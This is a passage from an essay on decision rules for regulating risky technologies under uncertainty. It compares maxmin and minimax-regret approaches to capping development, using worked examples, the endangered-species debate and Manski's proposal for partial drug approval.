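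In Weitzman's theorem, the extreme losses come from nature, and society can only spend more to reduce them. A cap on an irreversible technology, by contrast, removes the worst losses entirely, so the regulator can compare expected payoffs and choose a definite level.

### What the guarantee costs

Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that a regulator gives up little by choosing the cap with the best guarantee instead of the policy with the highest expected payoff. They argue this separately for regulators who learn quickly and for those who learn slowly.

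If the regulator learns quickly, an adaptive cap soon rises for a good technology and stops a bad one. No policy can do better than one set by a regulator who knows the truth immediately, so the adaptive cap can be only slightly worse than the best policy. This probably describes drugs tested in clinical trials and other technologies that scientists know how to test.

In the running example, the regulator needs very good evidence. Suppose L is 10 and a public test before development is equally likely to give the right answer in both states.

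| Accuracy of the test | What the adaptive cap guarantees |
|---|---|
| No test | 0.125 |
| 90% | 1.01 |
| 95% | 2.26 |
| 99% | 4.45 |
| 100% | 5 |

An informed developer with no cap would yield 5. A test that is right 95% of the time still yields less than half of that, because even a 5% chance of harm matters a lot at high levels. The table also shows how valuable such a test can be. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that regulators of technologies that are hard to learn about, such as AI, might fund their own evidence-gathering.

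The case for a slow regulator is weaker. Koh and Sanguanmoo reason that policies without a hard limit expose her to enormous losses, so by Proposition 2 the policy with the highest expected payoff also has a hard limit. They conclude that the gap between the two policies cannot be too large.

The running example shows how much this depends on the prior. At L = 10, if the developer learns the truth at once, a cap of 0.5 yields 0.25 and no cap yields 5. A regulator who puts the probability of weak optimism at 25% expects to lose about 2.4 by choosing the cap of 0.5 for its guarantee. A regulator who puts it above one half would have chosen a cap anyway, and expects to lose at most 0.06 by choosing 0.5 instead of the best cap.

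The conclusion can fail even when both policies are hard caps, because the caps may be set at very different levels. In the consumption example with even odds and a coefficient of 2, the cap with the best guarantee is zero, which is a ban. If there is a 1% chance that the developer is reckless and the developer is otherwise informed, the cost-benefit cap is 2.3 and yields 0.405. The ban gives up that benefit, which is about four fifths of the 0.5 that society could expect at most with full knowledge.

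These losses last only as long as the regulator's beliefs stay fixed. In the 2024 version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo treat fixed beliefs as an approximation of the short run, and stress that a robust policy need not hold technology back forever. But a regulator who learns slowly may have to keep the cap low for a long time. If she thinks the developer is probably well informed and not reckless, she needs a reason beyond expected payoffs to accept those losses.

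## Should the worst case decide?

A regulator who gives up expected benefits for a guarantee needs a reason to give the worst case special weight. The best-known argument comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who was looking for principles of justice rather than rules for technology. Rawls thought it reasonable to pick the option with the least bad worst outcome if three conditions held together:

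- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- She cares little about gains above the minimum she can be sure of.
- The other options could lead to outcomes she can hardly accept.

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that regulators should take precautions against the worst case when they don't know the odds, have relatively little to gain from taking the risk, and could face a disaster if they do. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses an example. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, while option B will either pay you $50 or earn you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B looks sensible, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot. If you knew that risk was one in ten million, you might prefer A. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, which rules out far-fetched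 disasters.

### Do the conditions hold for a cap?

The lack of probabilities is the easiest condition to accept. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls it a major blind spot in US cost-benefit analysis and reports that experts have no agreed method for handling uncertain catastrophes. A regulator can't list every way a developer might learn, let alone say how likely each one is.

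Whether the worst outcomes are unacceptable depends on the technology. A pandemic from an engineered pathogen clearly would be unacceptable, while losses on a new kind of consumer loan usually would not.

The condition about gains is much harder to meet. In the running example with L = 10, a cap of 0.5 guarantees society 0.125, but society would expect 5 if the developer knew the truth from the start and faced no cap. Even in the consumption example, where the regulator is more averse to risk and the best guarantee comes from a ban, a fully informed developer could be worth as much to society as doubling consumption for certain, which few people would call a small gain.

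Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met Rawls's conditions. Sunstein replies that no government could stabilise the climate without caring about the cost, and that the modified crops example now looks badly out of date. Banning them could have deprived very poor people of cheap food. He also points out that the argument becomes trivial when the gains really are small, since people don't need a special rule to justify spending a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe.

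Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what society loses by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, with unknown probabilities. A regulator following the maxmin rule would ban it. But with only those two outcomes, a ban has the higher expected value only if the loss is more than 99.5% likely. The regulator can see that the ban is a poor choice without settling on a probability.

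In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) concludes that the maximin rule is generally bad for regulators to follow because it is likely to reduce well-being. He allows four exceptions. In two, the worst case is so bad or so likely that ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also recommend avoiding it. A third involves fat tails, which can also lead a cost-benefit regulator to a cap. Only the fourth, where nobody can assign probabilities, needs a separate argument for worst-case reasoning, and Sunstein still has doubts about it when precautions are very costly.

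### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought that the maxmin rule led to absurd decisions. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job close to home and an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago. She would have to fly to Chicago, and since the plane might crash, the maxmin rule requires her to take the bad job, however unlikely a crash is.

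Defenders reply that the rule does not apply to this choice, because people know roughly how often planes crash, and Sunstein agrees. He rejects the common claim that maxmin assumes infinite risk aversion, because that claim treats the chooser as if she had probabilities. Some economists say that she always does, because her choices reveal them. Sunstein answers that one could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but that wouldn't mean the dogs know the odds.

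The reply is weaker if the regulator knows something about the odds. Sunstein thinks complete ignorance is rare, and that regulators can usually at least place a probability within some range. Knowing only that range can change the decision.

In the running example with L = 10, suppose the regulator can use only caps, and either weak optimism holds or the developer learns the truth at once. Suppose also that she knows only an upper limit on the probability of weak optimism. Society does worse under weak optimism whatever the cap, so a worst-case regulator acts as if the probability were at that limit. She sets the cap at 0.67 if the limit is 75%, and sets no cap if it is 45%. She chooses 0.5 only if she can't rule out that weak optimism is certain.

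Harsanyi's approach to justice gave a person an equal chance of occupying each position in society. A regulator could likewise treat every case as equally likely, but Sunstein calls this rule arbitrary, and the running example shows why. With two cases, weak optimism has a probability of one half, and every cap from 1 to 10 has the same expected payoff. If the regulator splits the informed-developer case into two, one where the developer learned from its own tests and one where it learned from a rival's, the probability of weak optimism falls to one third. Under the rule, she should then set no cap, although she has learned nothing new.

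Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about morality more than about decision theory. Rawls left out probabilities in order to model people who are autonomous and treat each other as equals. That is a weak defence for a regulator who ignores probabilities, because she lacks them for want of evidence and may be able to get more. She might do better to argue that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when their probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) makes this argument, and finds risk avoidance a better basis for precaution than aversion to ambiguity. But a regulator who reasons this way still has to estimate probabilities, and she may accept a small risk of disaster if the benefits are large enough.

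### Which possibilities count

Gardiner requires threats to be credible, which leaves the regulator to decide which possibilities to take seriously. Some of the learning processes that Koh and Sanguanmoo allow are very unlikely, so it is reasonable to ask whether the case for a cap depends on them.

Suppose the regulator dismisses weak optimism as far-fetched and considers only a developer that learns nothing and one that learns the truth at once. She knows that the developer counts half the harm. The best worst-case cap is still 0.5, because the developer that learns nothing determines it. But the cap now improves the guarantee less. Without a cap, the guarantee is 0, whereas it was −4.5 when she took weak optimism seriously. The cap raises it by only 0.125, and society still loses 4.75 from the cap if the developer is well informed.

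Worst-case reasoning supports removing the cap only if she can rule out the possibility that the developer is ignorant of the danger. Suppose she is sure that the developer will begin with a private test that is right 99% of the time, whatever else it learns later. Society is then guaranteed about 4.4 with no cap, but only about 0.24 with a cap of 0.5. So the decision depends heavily on whether testing before development can reveal much about the danger.

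The best cap also depends on what the developer might want. If the regulator thinks the developer may ignore the harm entirely, the private test no longer protects society, because such a developer would carry on after failing it. The best cap then goes back to 0.5. To remove the cap, the regulator therefore needs evidence that developers act on bad news, as well as evidence that they learn a great deal.

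### When doing nothing is dangerous

Koh and Sanguanmoo set society's payoff from having no technology to zero. This is mostly harmless, even though it looks like an assumption that doing nothing is safe. A danger that the technology can't affect lowers every payoff by the same amount, so the best rule stays the same.

The result can change if the technology might reduce the danger. Suppose an outside threat, such as a natural pandemic, would cause society a loss of 10, and each unit of a beneficial technology would reduce that loss by 1. If the regulator knows that the threat has a 10% chance of happening, she adds 0.1 to the expected benefit of each beneficial unit, and the best cap rises from 0.5 to 0.55.

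A worst-case regulator who has no probability for the threat plans as if it were certain. An uninformed developer under a cap of 0.5 then leaves society with an expected payoff of −9.625. An unregulated developer that counts half the harm goes to level 1, where society's expected payoff is −9.5. Learning cannot lower this payoff, because the developer now ignores half of both the benefit and the harm, so its interests match society's. If the threat never appears, society can lose 4.5 through weak optimism, but that is still better than −9.5. No rule guarantees society a better payoff than leaving the developer unregulated.

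The remote possibility of a pandemic therefore removes the worst-case argument for the cap, just as the remote possibility of a plane crash decided which job to take. Advocates of rapid development could argue the same way for almost any technology by naming a disaster it might prevent.

Sunstein calls very large and unlikely benefits "miracles" and thinks they may be a mirror image of the worst case. Rowell (2020), in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, similarly sets "wonders" against catastrophes. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in 2024 that delaying technological progress forever would be "a different kind of tragedy", but a regulator can't use the maxmin rule to compare the two tragedies.

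### The dispute over endangered species

Environmental economists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to justify a safe minimum standard for endangered species. Under this standard, which goes back to the economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup, governments should keep enough of a species alive to prevent its extinction. Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, based a version of it on a game against nature and made an exception for cases where the social cost is unacceptably large. He regarded how much cost is acceptable as a question of fairness between generations.

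Bishop later changed his mind about the game. In *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard* (1991), Ready and Bishop found that two equally plausible games gave opposite answers. To see how this can happen in a simplified example, suppose that developing a piece of land is worth 10 but will destroy a plant, and that a medicine from the plant might be worth 100.

In one game, a new disease may appear, and the plant is certain to cure it. Without the plant, an outbreak would make society worse off by 100. In the other game, people already have the disease, and the plant may contain a cure that would make them better off by 100.

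| | Payoff if the plant proves useful | Payoff if it does not | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| New disease: develop the land | −90 | 10 | −90 |
| New disease: preserve the plant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Existing disease: develop the land | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Existing disease: preserve the plant | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The maxmin rule preserves the plant in the first game and destroys it in the second. Yet in both games, preserving the plant leaves society 90 better off if it proves useful and 10 worse off if it doesn't. The games differ only in how well off society is to begin with when the plant is useful. Ready and Bishop concluded that game theory could not justify the standard.

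Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, replied that it could. The decision is the same in both games if the decision-maker looks at regret instead of the worst payoff. Regret is the gap between what she gets and the most she could have got had she known the facts. In both games, the maximum regret is 90 for developing the land and 10 for preserving the plant. Under the minimax-regret rule, she chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, so she preserves the plant each time.

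This case for conservation depends on how much developing the land is worth. If development were worth 60, preserving the plant would have a maximum regret of 60, and developing the land would have a maximum regret of 40. The regret rule would then favour development in both games, though the maxmin rule would still favour preserving the plant in the first.

### Minimax regret and the height of the cap

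Leonard Savage, who proposed the regret rule in 1951, and later critics objected that maxmin can keep a decision-maker at the status quo whatever the evidence shows. For example, a regulator who assumes the worst about whether a technology is harmful will ban it even after a thousand successful tests, because no number of successes proves that it is safe.

In the running example, the regret rule leads to a much higher cap than the maxmin rule. Consider again only caps and the same two cases, with L = 10 and a developer that counts half the harm. If the regulator knew that the developer would learn the truth at once, she would set no cap and expect 5. A cap of c yields c/2, so its regret is

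5 − c/2.

If she knew that weak optimism would occur, she would choose a cap of 0.5 and expect 0.125. A cap of c, where c is at least 1, yields (1 − c)/2, so its regret is

0.125 − (1 − c)/2 = c/2 − 0.375.

Raising the cap reduces regret in the first case and increases it in the second. The maximum is lowest where the two are equal:

5 − c/2 = c/2 − 0.375, so c = 5.375.

Regret is then 2.3125 in both cases. A cap below 1 does worse, because its regret is more than 4.5 when the developer is informed.

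| Cap | Regret under weak optimism | Regret if the developer knows the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 4.5 |
| 5.375 | 2.3125 | 2.3125 |
| 10 (no restriction) | 4.625 | 0 |

The maxmin cap of 0.5 has the highest maximum regret in the table, slightly higher than having no cap. But the regret rule offers much less protection. Under weak optimism, its cap of 5.375 gives society an expected payoff of about −2.19, compared with 0.125 under the maxmin cap. A regulator who finds a loss of that size unacceptable has a good reason not to use the regret rule.

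The two rules also imply different probabilities. The cap of 0.5 has the highest expected payoff if weak optimism is certain, while the cap of 5.375 is among the best choices only if the two cases are equally likely. A regulator may find even odds easier to defend than certainty, though the regret rule gives no evidence for either.

Another weakness is that regret depends on which other options are available. For any L of at least 1.25, the minimax-regret cap in this example is L/2 + 0.375. If engineers discover that the technology could reach level 100 instead of 10, this cap rises from 5.375 to 50.375, although nobody has learned anything about the technology's safety. The maxmin cap is 0.5 in both cases.

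The regret rule favours a cap of 5.375 only if the regulator can't use the rising charge described earlier. That charge does as well as the best cap in both cases, so if she knows that the developer counts half the harm, she can use it and have no regret.

The regret rule doesn't always lead to a loose cap. In the consumption example, suppose the regulator's coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, the odds are even and L is very large. The developer either knows the truth or recklessly goes as far as the rules allow. With a cap of c, regret is (e^c + e^(−c) − 2)/2 if the developer is reckless and e^(−c)/2 if it is informed. These are equal when e^c = 2, so the regret rule sets a cap that lets consumption double or halve. The maxmin rule would ban the technology. The potential loss grows so much faster than the potential gain that even a regulator who worries about missed benefits sets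 a strict limit. That limit barely changes as L rises.

### Partial adoption

The economist Charles Manski has used the minimax-regret rule to argue that governments should often adopt a new policy or treatment for only some people. In *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008), he finds that when nobody knows which of two policies is better, the rule always assigns some people to each, unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections to treating people differently.

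Suppose an existing treatment saves 50% of patients, and a new one would save somewhere between 30% and 80%. If a fraction x of patients gets the new treatment, maximum regret is the larger of

0.3(1 − x) and 0.2x.

The first is the loss from giving too few people a good treatment, and the second is the loss from giving too many people a bad one. They are equal when x is 60%, and maximum regret is then 12 lives per 100 patients. Maximum regret would be 20 if everyone got the new treatment and 30 if nobody did. Under the maxmin rule, nobody would get the new treatment, because it might be worse than the old one.

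The fraction changes as evidence comes in. If trials show that the new treatment saves at least 45% of patients, the regret rule gives it to 86% of the next group. If they instead show that it saves at most 55%, the fraction falls to 20%. Everyone should get the new treatment once its lowest possible success rate exceeds 50%.

In *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, Manski (2007) proposed approving drugs in a similar way. A company could sell a limited amount of a new drug while long trials continued, and the limit would rise as the evidence became stronger. The regulator would make a final decision once it knew enough. In 2009, he suggested a practical version for the US Food and Drug Administration, arguing that it would produce better evidence and reduce the harm from mistaken approvals and rejections.

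This resembles an adaptive cap, but the reason for the limit is different. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator limits the technology because the developer may go too far on weak evidence. Manski's planner, who has no such conflict with anyone, limits a new treatment because she might be wrong about it, and uses some of it because she might also be wrong about the old one. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski adds that a society which always favours existing policies may never learn the merits of new ones.

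The blog Healthcare Economist objects that even an expert could not say whether releasing 1,000 or 1,200 doses is best. It also predicts that partial approval will be hard to defend politically, because people will ask why patients can't have a drug that works, or why anyone should have one that might be harmful. Longer trials would also make drugs more expensive to develop. The first objection is not strong, since a rough limit may still be better than approving a drug for everyone or no one. The political objection is more serious, because a regulator under pressure from patients may raise the limit before the evidence justifies it.

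Partial adoption works well for most drugs because a bad treatment harms only the people who take it. It offers much less protection when harm can spread. Allowing only a fifth of laboratories to work with a dangerous pathogen may make an accident less likely, but it would not confine an outbreak to a fifth of the population.
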